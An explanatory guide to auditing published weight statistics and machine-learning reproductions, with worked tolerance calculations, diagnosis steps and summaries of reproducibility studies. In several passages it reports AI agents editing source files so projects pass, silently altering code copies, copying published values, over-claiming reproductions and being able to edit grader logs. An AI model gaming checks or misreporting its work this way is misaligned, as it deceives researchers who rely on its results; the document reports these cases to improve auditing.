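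Showing that α predicts accuracy requires evidence from outside the weights. *SETOL* claims that α correlates with accuracy among models trained in ordinary ways. The MNIST experiments show that intervening can break this link, and that α between 2 and 6 is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. The correlation can still be useful when nobody intervenes. To test that, one could train many models from the same initialization distribution, vary the amount of data or training, and check whether α predicts test accuracy better than the training loss does.

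Pruning offers some evidence that α carries information about layers. When the pruning method SparseGPT removed 80 percent of LLaMA-7B's weights, pruning all layers equally gave an average accuracy of 33.4 percent on seven tasks. Setting each layer's pruning amount by α gave 36.6 percent, and using FARMS to measure α gave 37.5 percent. The benefit disappeared with another method, Wanda, where equal pruning gave 35.7 percent, α gave 34.1 percent and FARMS gave 35.8 percent. Even the gain with SparseGPT might come from something that varies with α, such as a layer's depth. Assigning the same pruning amounts by depth alone would test this.

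## Finding the cause of a disagreement

An auditor can have the right file and a sensible formula and still get a number that differs from the published one. Any link in the chain could be responsible, and often more than one is. People who guess tend to stop at the first change that brings the two numbers together, whether or not it is the real cause. Working in a fixed order reduces that risk:

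1. Choose the published number to test, and decide how large a difference counts as agreement.
2. Run the authors' code, if they released any, on the authors' file.
3. Run independently written code on the same file, using every choice the paper states.
4. Test the independent code on a small matrix with a known answer.
5. Change one choice at a time and record how the result moves.
6. Run every plausible combination of choices, and check any match against a second published number.

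The last two steps are only needed if the numbers still disagree after the fourth.

### How close is close enough

The best published value to reproduce is one for a single matrix, printed to at least three digits. A mean over layers also depends on how the layers were combined, and a value read off a plot may be wrong by several percent.

The tolerance has up to three parts, the first of which is rounding. A printed 0.119 can stand for anything from 0.1185 to 0.1195, or ±0.4 percent, while a printed 0.12 allows ±4 percent.

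The second is seed variation, which matters only if the analysis involved a random draw, such as a subsample of vectors. The auditor repeats the calculation with *n* seeds and gets a mean $\bar x$ and a standard deviation *s*. The published value came from a single draw, so it has its own scatter. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, 95 percent of new draws fall within

$$\bar x \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}},$$

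where *t* is a multiplier from Student's *t* distribution. This comes to about 2.1*s* for 20 seeds and 3.0*s* for five. A common mistake is to use $t s/\sqrt n$, which describes the uncertainty in the auditor's mean. With 20 seeds, that makes the tolerance 4.6 times too small.

The third part is numerical error, which the auditor can estimate by repeating the calculation at 32-bit and 64-bit precision or in two libraries. For norms and participation ratios, this error is usually smaller than the last printed digit. For a numerical rank, or a power-law exponent with a searched cutoff, it can be larger than any reasonable tolerance, so it makes sense to compare the thresholds or cutoffs first.

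Adding the parts gives a cautious tolerance. For a published value of 0.119, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 over 20 seeds and a numerical error of 0.00001, the tolerance is 0.0005 + 0.0009 + 0.00001, or about 0.0014.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, use the same kind of interval to judge reproductions of machine-learning results. They write the result of an attempt as

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon .$$

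Here μ is the average result of the experiment as specified, *D* is the shift caused by departing from that specification, and ε is random variation. Repeating a run averages out ε but leaves *D* unchanged. If the formula is wrong, the results from a hundred seeds will therefore agree with one another but still differ from the published number.

To estimate μ and the size of ε, five people reproduced each result on separate servers, starting from the same version of the original code. A result is compatible if it lies within 3.04*s* or 1 percent of the mean of the five results, whichever is larger, where *s* is their standard deviation. For example, if the five accuracies are 69.8, 70.0, 70.1, 70.2 and 70.4 percent, then 3.04*s* is 0.68 and 1 percent of the mean is 0.70, so accuracies from 69.4 to 70.8 percent are compatible.

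The 1 percent minimum suits training runs but is too loose for most weight statistics. In a tail of 200 eigenvalues, including the cutoff value in the count changes α by less than 0.5 percent, so a 1 percent tolerance would hide this difference between two programs' estimators. The interval also widens with the noise, so noisier experiments more easily count as reproduced. If *s* is 5 percent of the mean, any result within 15 percent of the mean counts as agreement.

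### Running the authors' code

Released code often fails to reproduce the published number. Wang and colleagues selected 1,463 results from 36 spotlight papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, after excluding papers that lacked usable code or needed too much computing power. Five human reproducers obtained values compatible with 1,029 of the results, or 70 percent. They computed another 183 but got incompatible values, so 15 percent of the results they could compute disagreed with the paper. Missing files, software conflicts or bugs blocked 186 more, and the remaining 65 needed more computing power or access than the reproducers had.

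Wang and colleagues then tested how much of the difficulty comes from missing information. They gave the 1,029 compatible results to coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) based on four models from Anthropic and Google. Each agent received either the original code or a package that another agent had prepared, with repaired code, a working software environment, launch scripts and a guide to the decisions involved. The package raised the average success rate from 76.4 to 92.6 percent. The strongest model gained 5.5 percentage points and the weakest 23.2, which suggests that strong models had been filling in missing details themselves. In one round of tests, the package turned 813 failures into successes but also turned 136 successes into failures.

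Some of the failures had causes that an auditor of weight statistics would recognize. One paper did not state how to combine four distances, so one agent added them and got 60, while the agent with the package averaged them and got 15. Another repository's data loader gave all 10,000 validation images the same label without raising an error. The loss was 8.898 instead of the published 2.303, and fixing the loader brought it to 2.288.

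When the paper and the code conflict, Wang and colleagues follow the paper because they want to test the experiment it describes. An auditor tracing a published number should try both versions, since the code may have produced that number. A separate search by AI agents recorded 238 contradictions between papers and code, affecting 669 of the selected results, but no human has checked that count.

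If the authors' code does return the published number, the auditor can compare its intermediate values with those of the independent program, and it is fastest to start in the middle of the chain. If the matrices match after preprocessing, the cause is in the formula or a later link. Otherwise, it comes before the formula. Three such comparisons are enough to find one fault among seven links, provided that each one checks a norm and a few individual entries as well as the spectrum.

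### A matrix with a known answer

The identity matrix is a poor test of effective-rank code because every formula gives the same result on it. A better test matrix gives a different answer for each mistake the auditor wants to catch. For the participation ratio, this one is small enough to check by hand:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The test matrix's nonzero squared singular values are 8 and 2, so its participation ratio is 100/68 = 1.47. Code that uses the singular values without squaring them returns 1.80. Subtracting the average row first gives 1.00, and subtracting each row's own average gives 1.32. A single run therefore shows which of the four calculations the program performs.

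Testing on a small matrix misses errors that appear only at full size, such as a fused tensor split in the wrong place. For fitted matrices, someone else's published file can serve as the known answer. The code behind *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* passed such a test on a Qwen3.5-4B lens. The magnitude ratio between the refitted and published lenses was 0.9985, in addition to the close cosine similarity mentioned earlier.

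### Why the order of changes matters

Suppose a paper analyses unit vectors with *d* = 4,096 and a mean squared cosine of 0.002 between distinct vectors. It uses 20,000 vectors, divides the participation ratio by *d*, and reports a normalized value of 0.119, but it doesn't state the number of vectors or the divisor. An auditor uses 2,000 vectors, divides by the number of vectors *N*, and gets 0.200.

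By the sample-size formula, the participation ratio is 400 for 2,000 vectors and 488 for 20,000. The two choices give four possible results:

| | Divided by *N* | Divided by *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 vectors | 0.200 | 0.098 |
| 20,000 vectors | 0.024 | 0.119 |

The auditor has to account for a gap of 0.081 between the starting result, 0.200, and the corrected one, 0.119. Correcting the denominator first lowers the result by 0.102, to 0.098, and correcting *N* then raises it by 0.021. Correcting *N* first lowers the result by 0.176, to 0.024, and correcting the denominator then raises it by 0.095. The denominator therefore accounts for 126 percent of the gap if it is corrected first and −117 percent if it is corrected second.

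Neither share is more correct. A common way to settle such questions is to average the shares from the two orders, which attributes 95 percent of the gap to the sample size. But the two shares are −26 and 217 percent, so the average is far from both.

The order matters so much here because, as long as the auditor divides by *N*, changing *N* also changes the denominator. The choices can be separated by restating them as how many vectors to analyse and which number to divide by. Going from 2,000 vectors to 20,000 then multiplies the result by 1.22, and changing the divisor from 2,000 to 4,096 multiplies it by 0.49, whichever change is made first.

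Other choices can't be separated this way, because the effect of one depends on another. For example, the effect of centring depends on the formula. In the earlier example with a shared direction, centring raised the participation ratio from 4 to 4,095 but barely changed the entropy rank on singular values.

The example also shows why testing one change at a time is not enough. Correcting *N* alone moves the result from 0.081 above the target to 0.095 below it, so an auditor who kept only the changes that brought the result closer would discard the right sample size. An auditor who corrected for the sample size by leaving out the self-pairs would get 500/4,096 = 0.122, which is the better estimate for the population but falls outside the range that rounds to 0.119. Five two-way choices have 120 orders but only 32 combinations, so a table of all the combinations is shorter and more informative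 than a list of shares.

### An early disagreement over SAEs

An exchange from the early days of released SAEs shows several of these steps. One researcher had published SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and statistics on their quality. A second researcher used different code to recompute the statistics for layers 1 and 7, which were chosen more or less at random.

Two of the statistics, L0 (the average number of dictionary vectors with a nonzero coefficient) and L1 (the sum of the coefficients), matched between the two programs. Both depend on the activations entering the SAE, so the programs were probably reading the same activations and the fault probably lay elsewhere.

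The second researcher's values for variance explained were slightly lower, at 92 and 82 percent. This statistic compares the SAE's error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar x$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction of *x*. The original code had not subtracted the mean, which makes the denominator too large and the SAE look better. If the error is 8, the spread is 100 and the mean contributes another 100, the result is 96 percent instead of 92. But when the first researcher corrected the code, the values hardly changed. The missing mean was a real error with little effect in this case, so finding a difference between two programs is only the first half of a diagnosis. The other half is measuring how much it changes the result.

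The researchers also disagreed about the share of dictionary vectors that ever activate. The second researcher had measured this on only 8,192 tokens. A vector that activates on average once in 10,000 tokens has a 44 percent chance of never activating in a sample that size, so the smaller sample overstates the number of dead vectors.

The largest disagreement was over GPT-2 small's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations. Without this replacement, the loss is normally about 3.3 on such text. The second researcher got 5.95 for layer 1 and 4.29 for layer 7, much worse than the published values. Switching to the text collection used in training raised the losses to 6.45 and 4.38. The first researcher then suspected that the programs treated an offset vector differently. Changing how the vector was treated gave reasonable losses for one SAE but not for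 others, which ruled out this explanation.

A third person found the cause. The first researcher trained and evaluated the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, whereas the second used longer ones. The SAEs' performance dropped sharply beyond 128 tokens. The second researcher reproduced the published losses after limiting passages to that length, so both sets of numbers were correct for the passages used. The second researcher's own SAEs, trained on a small Pythia model, did not deteriorate on longer passages, so testing only those would not have revealed that length mattered.

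### The J-lens on GPT-2

The failed J-lens replication on GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because it changed the model, the code and the sample size all at once. Its author then varied several choices separately, which narrows the possible explanations.

The first check replaced the fitted matrix with the identity, which should turn the J-lens into the logit lens, and the two outputs were identical. This confirms the normalization and unembedding steps but doesn't test the fitted matrix. The second check, on the derivatives, tests the calculation behind the matrix, but it would miss both the wrong-layer error mentioned earlier and a mistake in averaging over positions.

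Raising the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 barely changed the result, so a small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Omitting early positions mattered far more. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, but its average rank for the correct token at early layers kept improving, from 1,937 with 16 positions omitted to 408 with 32, so we can't tell from this test how good it could get. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports no meaningful gain from omitting early positions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

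The replication also covered GPT-2 medium and reported that the J-lens beat the logit lens in one of 23 layers. But the ranks it gives for that layer are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens. Lower ranks are better, so either the labels or the count must be wrong. On tokens up to five places ahead, the J-lens did worse in GPT-2 medium too, and the gap was wider at five places than at one. Given the lens's purpose, these results on later tokens are the more serious evidence against it on these models.

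The original claim rests on two kinds of test that the GPT-2 replication did not include. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept appearing in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "Mars" when the answer is "red". They counted the concept as recovered if it ranked among a lens's top *k* tokens at any layer. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets, though only modestly on two. The researchers also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the model's activations. On prompts that need several steps of reasoning, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens direction.

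*The Jacobian lens*, a web page with an interactive demonstration, reports an independent run on the same six sets of prompts, using the original measure. The J-lens scored higher on all six. On the set about typing errors, it scored 0.781 against 0.432, where 1 means that the lens always ranks the concept first. The run must have used a different model, because the Claude weights are not public.

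GPT-2 may also be an unfavourable model for the comparison. The J-lens is meant to correct for changes in how a model represents concepts from layer to layer, which the logit lens ignores. The effect of ignoring them varies by model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the logit lens failed entirely on the BLOOM and OPT models. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked the correct token between 1 and 43 at every layer, so the J-lens has little to correct.

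The replication therefore gives good reason not to expect better token predictions from a J-lens on small GPT-2 models, at least with this code and few prompts. It provides little evidence about intermediate concepts in larger models. Running Anthropic's code on GPT-2 with 1,000 prompts would separate the effect of the model from the effects of the code and the sample. The six sets of prompts would test more directly whether the lens finds intermediate concepts, but only on tasks GPT-2 can solve, because a lens can't find "Mars" if the model never works it out.

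### A subset the report did not mention

Choices that authors leave out can be as small as one expression in the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that evaluates interpretability research by running it. They tested it on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent had tried to replicate a known result, ten in which an agent had explored an open question, and ten repositories written by people. For each project, a fresh session repeated the experiments from the plan and the code without seeing the final report. Another agent then compared the new results with the originals and failed any that deviated by more than 5 percent.

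In one project, an agent looked for the parts of a model that complete three-letter acronyms. It tested them by correlating their output scores with the full model's, and reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, about 9 percent higher, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs. The original code used only the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`), but the report did not mention this. The replication followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The human expert who reviewed the project had not noticed the difference.

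Rerunning the calculation on the same 20 examples should return 0.66, which would confirm the cause. A flat 5 percent tolerance can't show whether the gap is meaningful. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across examples, a value near 0.7 from 20 random examples has a standard error of about 0.11, so a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The omission is still a fault in the report, but there is no sign that the agent picked the examples to get a better number, since the full dataset gave the higher value.

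MechEvalAgent's judgements agreed with those of human experts more than 80 percent of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts identified, and 51 they missed. Agreement fell to about 45 percent on average for versions that could not run the code. These figures come from a small study in which one expert reviewed each project, and all three experts were on the research team.

Bai and colleagues also describe failures that could affect an audit run by an AI agent. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to make a project pass. Even when told to copy and rerun the exact code, it occasionally ran only some functions or silently altered the copy. Hashing the code before and after the run would reveal changes to the original files, and comparing the copy with the original would reveal omissions or changes in the copy.

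### Searching until something matches

Running all plausible combinations is a good way to find a cause, but with enough combinations, one will match the published value by accident. Suppose wrong combinations give values spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a hundredfold range. Each then has a 1.8 percent chance of matching a number printed to two digits and a 0.18 percent chance of matching one printed to three. The table shows the probability of at least one accidental match.

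| Combinations tried | Two printed digits | Three printed digits |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 48% | 6% |
| 500 | over 99% | 60% |

If the same combination must also match a second, independent three-digit number, the probability of a chance match among 500 combinations falls to about 0.2 percent. It helps to set that second number aside before the search starts. A different statistic for the same layer is better than the same statistic for the next layer, because a wrong combination that matches one layer will often match the next one too.

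An auditor should also fix the list of combinations beforehand and give a reason for each option, such as a library's default setting or a formula in a paper the authors cite. Wang and colleagues set stricter rules for their human reproducers, who may not resolve an ambiguity by choosing the interpretation that best matches the published score. They must also choose any unspecified seeds before seeing results, and may not repeat valid runs until one comes close. The rules differ because a reference measurement should not depend on the published score, whereas a search for a cause has to use it. A match found by searching is therefore a hypothesis about what the authors did, to be tested against the second number.

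The GPT-2 replication describes a search that briefly seemed to succeed. It tried keeping only the largest entries of the lens matrix and setting the rest to zero. With 1 percent of the entries left, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, after losing at all 11. But across 60 prompts, the altered lens ranked only nine different tokens first, and its top choices were generic filler such as commas and spaces. The replication rejected the result after looking at these tokens, because common tokens are often correct and the lens had scored well while hardly responding to the prompt.

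Agents can also reach a matching number without doing the measurement. In the ReproBridge tests, agents could see the published scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 869 matching results from the original code in one round, and an automated auditor rejected 173 of them for faults such as copying a value or calculating the wrong statistic. With the prepared packages, it rejected only 6 of 938. When people checked a sample of 818 outcomes, they found that the auditor had caught 31 of 39 invalid ones and wrongly rejected 4 valid ones. Hiding the target from whoever runs the code, as Bai and colleagues did, keeps them from working towards it but also prevents them from searching for the cause of a disagreement. Whoever audits a statistic can avoid both problems by running the stated choices before looking at the target and searching for the cause only afterwards.

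### Five verdicts

A bare "failed to reproduce" covers very different situations, from a missing file to an arithmetic error. Five verdicts keep them apart:

| Verdict | What the auditor has established |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | Independent code with the stated choices gives a result within the tolerance. |
| Reproduced only under an unstated choice | The result matches after the auditor fills in something the paper omits, and a second number confirms it. |
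| Not reproduced, cause known | The stated choices give a different number, and the auditor can produce the published one by making a specific change that contradicts the paper. |
| Not reproduced, cause unknown | The stated choices give a different number, and no plausible combination explains the published one. |
| Not testable | The file, the matrix or a necessary detail is unavailable. |

The invented 0.119 would fall under the second verdict if another number confirmed the match, because the paper stated neither the sample size nor the denominator. If the paper had said it divided by *N*, the same calculation would support the third verdict. The acronym correlation would also fall under the second verdict if the first 20 examples gave 0.66 and another figure from the project matched. Outsiders cannot test Sonnet 4.5's J-space curve, and no result on GPT-2, a different model, can change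 that verdict.

The auditor should use "cause known" only if switching one identified choice back and forth produces both numbers. The missing mean in the SAE code would not have met this standard, because correcting it hardly changed the result.

A verdict of "cause unknown" leaves open whether the published number is wrong, because the fault may lie in the auditor's code or in a choice nobody thought to vary. In the SAE exchange, "cause unknown" would have been the right verdict on the prediction loss until the third person thought to check the length of the passages. A list of the combinations already tried, with the result of each, lets the next person build on them instead of repeating them.

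## Recording the analysis so that results can be compared

Even when an auditor reproduces a statistic, readers need to know which choices the auditor found in the paper and which were guesses. A record with one row per choice shows this, and it lets two auditors who disagree compare their work row by row.

### A filled-in record

Suppose a paper reports a "normalized effective rank" of 0.312 for an SAE dictionary of 32,768 vectors in a model with *d* = 2,048, and a stable rank of 41.7 for the same sample of vectors. The table is an auditor's record for the normalized effective rank. "Stated" means the paper gives the choice, "code" means the auditor found it in the authors' code, and "guessed" means neither the paper nor the code settled it.

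| Choice | Entry | Source | What a reader cannot resolve without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and hash | Layer 12 dictionary, latest revision before publication, full SHA-256 | File stated, revision guessed | Whether both people had the same numbers |
| Tensor | `W_dec`, one vector per row | Code | Whether the authors measured the dictionary or the SAE's other large matrix, which computes the coefficients |
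| Preprocessing | Each vector scaled to length 1 | Code | Whether a different spectrum comes from the file or from rescaling |
| Precision | 32-bit file, 64-bit arithmetic | File from code, arithmetic guessed | Whether the smallest singular values are rounding errors |
| Formula | Participation ratio of squared singular values | Stated | Which effective rank the number is |
| Centring | None | Guessed | Whether a direction shared by all vectors counts |
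| Denominator | *d* = 2,048 | Code | Whether the value is comparable with one from another model |
| Sample size and selection | 5,000 vectors, random, without replacement | Size stated, selection from code | How much of a gap is sampling bias |
| Seeds | 0 to 19 | Guessed | How far the value moves by chance |
| Aggregation | None, one layer | Stated | Whether a single value hides a mean, a median or a pooled spectrum |
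| Fit cutoff | Not applicable | Stated, since the formula involves no fit | For a power law, where the tail starts |
| Software version | NumPy 2.3 | Code | Whether a default setting has changed |
| Tolerance | ±0.0018 | Set by the auditor | Whether the auditor chose the tolerance to fit the result |

With these choices, the average over the 20 seeds is 0.3118, well within the tolerance of the published value. An auditor should also report how the result would change if each guess were wrong. Here every revision of the file holds the same dictionary, and 32-bit arithmetic changes the result by less than 0.00001, so those guesses don't affect the comparison. The guess of no centring matters, because centring would raise the value to 0.469. The stable rank confirms that guess, since the uncentred vectors also give 41.7. The verdict is "reproduced only under an unstated choice".

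The fit cutoff has its own row because a blank could mean either that the analysis doesn't use one or that the auditor forgot to record it. A script can record the hash, the tensor's name and shape, the seeds and the software version as it runs, which is more reliable than filling them in from memory.

### What to publish with the number

The most useful thing to publish alongside an effective rank is the full list of singular values, which takes little space. The 224 weight matrices in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B have about 721,000 singular values in total. They take 5.8 megabytes as 64-bit numbers, while the model itself takes about 16 gigabytes.

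With the list, a reader can compute any effective rank without the model, including one that the original analysis didn't consider. In the earlier example, the squares of the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.727, 0.182, 0.045 and 0.045. The Rényi effective rank with *q* = 3 is a compromise between the stable rank and the participation ratio, and equals one divided by the square root of the sum of the cubed shares. The cubes add up to 0.391, so the result is 1.60, between the stable rank of 1.38 and the participation ratio of 1.77. The same list gives both norms and a power-law exponent under any cutoff rule. The list has to be complete, because the 100 largest values aren't enough to compute an entropy rank that depends on thousands of small ones.

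Singular values can't show what centring would do. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) has singular values √2 and 0, and so does one with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Subtracting the average row turns the first into zeros and leaves the second unchanged. One extra list solves this problem. If *W* has *N* rows $x_i$ with average μ, then

$$\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top = W^\top W - N\mu\mu^\top .$$

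$W^\top W$ is diagonal in the basis of the matrix's input directions, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal. Readers can therefore compute the centred spectrum from the published eigenvalues if the paper also gives *N* and the coordinates of μ in that basis (at most *d* more numbers).

Subsampling is harder. For vectors of equal length, the sample-size formula lets a reader predict the participation ratio of any large random sample. There is no such formula for the stable rank or the 90% dimension, or for a sample that favours frequent tokens. Authors should therefore publish a curve of each statistic against sample size. In the invented example, samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 vectors give 0.206, 0.312 and 0.333, and the whole dictionary gives 0.350. With these values, a reader who got 0.350 from the whole dictionary could see that the paper's 0.312 is not an error.

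An audit should report the raw value, 639, alongside the normalized one so that readers can choose another denominator. It should also include results for each layer with any average, because an average could hide one layer with an extreme value.

Research on AI agents has a similar problem, because researchers publish scores and discard the runs behind them. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) propose publishing the complete record of each run, the rule that turned it into a score, and a "drops manifest" that lists what the score left out. When they rescored saved outputs and changed only the rule, scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points. They also used saved records to study questions the original papers had not covered, and found that in one safety benchmark, 20.6 percent of the responses certified as safe had made forbidden tool calls.

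Masters and colleagues also inspected 50 popular code repositories and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. A weight analysis likewise needs to report how many matrices failed or were skipped. If a singular value decomposition fails on 2 of Llama's 224 matrices and the program continues, the published mean covers only 222 matrices.

Saved intermediate results are also easy to check. *Only Means Only*, a 2026 paper on image editing, takes its numbers from saved records, and the files behind them have SHA-256 hashes. The paper reports that a second, independent pass over the saved rows reproduced several of its estimates exactly. Such a check covers only the steps after saving, so recomputing an effective rank from a published list of singular values would miss an error in choosing the tensor.

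### Stating deviations and fixing choices in advance

A note on a deviation should include the paper's choice, the auditor's choice, the reason for the change and its effect on the number. For example, a note might read, "The paper used 5,000 random vectors. We used all 32,768 because we wanted the value for the released dictionary. This raised the result from 0.312 to 0.350." If the auditor can't run the analysis with the paper's choice, the note should list the effect as unknown. "We made minor changes to the code" is not enough, because the reader can't tell whether the changes affected the result.

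The auditor should settle the published number to test, the statistic, the tolerance and the seeds before seeing any results. If the paper states everything and the calculation involves no randomness, only the tolerance is left to settle. When searching for the cause of a disagreement, the auditor should label any choice added to the list of candidates after the search began.

A dated, public commit of these choices is usually enough. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a study of air-pollution forecasts, fixed its design and thresholds in a dated internal document, then ran its confirmation test once without adjustment. It acknowledges that this document does not replace independent verification, because outsiders have to trust the dates.

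Plans also change for good reasons. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), a biology paper, kept its choices in a hashed file and logged eight amendments, each with the observation that prompted it. It also links every number to the stage of the code that produced it. Even so, only four of the eight intended variants ran in an earlier version, because the code passed some settings to a model twice and silently ignored the resulting error. Hashing the plan can't detect this kind of bug, since it only shows whether the file has changed.

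### Asking the authors first

Before publishing a failure to reproduce a result, an auditor should write to the original authors, who may know the missing choice. The disagreement over GPT-2's SAEs ended only because the people involved compared notes and one of them thought of passage length. The letter is most productive when it contains the record, a short script that produces the auditor's number, and specific questions about the rows of the record that the auditor had to guess. "Did you subtract the mean vector before computing the spectrum?" is much easier to answer than "Why can't we reproduce your result?"

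The letter should also give a planned publication date at least a few weeks away and ask whether the auditor may quote the reply. People often misremember old code, so the auditor should check that any explanation the authors offer reproduces the published number. If it does, the auditor should change the verdict and credit the authors for the missing detail. If they don't reply, the report should say so without treating silence as an admission.

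### Two proposals for interpretability research

Reproductions and corrections often end up in forum comments or chat servers, where later readers may never find them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a shared platform where researchers would post reproductions, negative results and partial results, comment on specific plots, and revise their comments. Practices that proved useful would become guidelines. A tool would also trace each claim to the evidence it depends on and warn people following the claim if any of that evidence failed.

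Lan and colleagues motivate this by citing two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performs the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

They also describe an audit of an imaginary medical study. The auditors record the exact checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware, code commit and test set, then reproduce the main plots. The study's claim fails only when they stop measuring the probability of the label "urgent" and instead measure the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non urgent". Under the new measure, several components that had seemed important have little effect or the opposite effect.

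Lan and colleagues answer the objection that standards would restrict research by saying that theirs would be minimal and open to revision. They also reject the objection that the field is too young, arguing that starting early will reveal where people disagree. The platform has no active users yet, so neither answer has been tested, and there is no evidence that the platform would catch more errors than existing forums. Even without it, authors could now follow the suggestion to report thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format that lets auditors recompute the statistics.

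Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, address a narrower problem, the unstated assumptions behind causal claims. If switching off part of a model changes its output, that part matters somehow, but calling it *the* mechanism also assumes no parallel route is involved. Lin and Liu chose ten well-known papers from four areas of interpretability, and one person coded all ten. No paper had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partly and four not at all. Five used a measure of success, such as an intervention's effect, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim needed, and three more did so in part.

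In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. Lin and Liu emphasize that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which can't show whether the main text has one. This result therefore adds almost nothing to the first audit. The coders agreed on only 57 percent of papers when judging how far assumptions were disclosed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a success measure for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They describe the ten-paper sample as hand-picked and do not claim that it shows how common the problem is.

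As a remedy, Lin and Liu propose a disclosure protocol with five requirements. Authors would say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. Lin and Liu concede that authors could fill these sections with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for substance. Weight statistics need causal assumptions only when someone draws a causal conclusion from them, but the last requirement applies to them either way. The invented record meets it for the guess about centring by giving the centred value, 0.469.

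### Tracing each number to a command

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) required strict record-keeping when they tested whether AI agents could reproduce results from 100 papers presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they fixed one result, the criterion for matching it and a computing budget before any agent started. Each agent had to submit a report with the measured values, the files that supported them, its changes to the authors' release, anything that blocked it, and one command that would reproduce the number from a clean start.

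A separate language model then graded the evidence, with instructions to treat the agent's report as unverified and trace every number to the command that produced it. The agents' own verdicts were unreliable in both directions. In 400 attempts, the four agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the grader credited 73. One agent claimed 43 and was credited with 10, while another claimed 19 and was credited with 27.

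| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% |
| Data, no code | 15% |

The best agent failed on most papers, even with everything released. An auditor of weight statistics would recognize some of the failures. In 38 attempts the agent measured the wrong released file, and in 63 it wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. For seven papers, a setting in a released model card or configuration file differed from the one in the paper.

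Nobody reproduced the papers by hand, so when 76 attempts ran the right procedure but missed the target, Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent, the hardware, random variation or the paper caused the mismatch. Each agent tried each paper at most once, and they left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. The auditor's verdicts matched those of human graders fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 (1 would be perfect). However, the agents could edit the logs that the auditor relied on, and nothing would have detected it. Storing the logs where the program under test can't change them would prevent this.

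### The cost of keeping records

The usual objection is that this takes time researchers would rather spend on new work. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) acknowledges that preparing everything needed to reproduce an experiment can be very time-consuming, and adds that some researchers may fear exposing mistakes in their code.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check whether 56,800 papers from five AI conferences documented seven items, including code, data, software versions and experimental settings. In 2024, 64 percent of the empirical papers shared code and used open data, up from 11 percent in 2014, but only 1.7 percent documented all seven items.

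Documentation was already improving before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, so requiring a form may not be the main way to improve it. Some items improved faster afterwards. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing their hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 points a year after it. These figures come from a study with no comparison group, so the checklist may not have caused the faster rise.

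Detailed notes on code may also matter less than the code itself. Gundersen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, report that 86 percent of papers with shared code and data were at least partly reproducible, against 33 percent of those with data alone. Reproducibility was associated with good documentation of the data but not of the code. The samples were tiny, however. Coakley and colleagues note that the percentages represent 6 of 7 papers and 5 of 15.

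AI systems may reduce the work of reproducing results. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that they cut the work for several computing experiments to between a sixth and a quarter of what it would have been, for about $34 in model fees. This estimate is rough because it relies on the researchers' recollections of how long similar work used to take. In RECLAIM, an attempt cost $12.21 on average, but most attempts failed, so the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66.

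A weight statistic needs much less documentation than a training run because it often involves just one file and one short script. Most of the effort goes into reconstructing choices months later, which authors can avoid by saving the record when they compute the statistic. An auditor with only an hour should publish the file hash, the script and the list of guessed choices, because a reader can recover most of the other rows from the hash and script.
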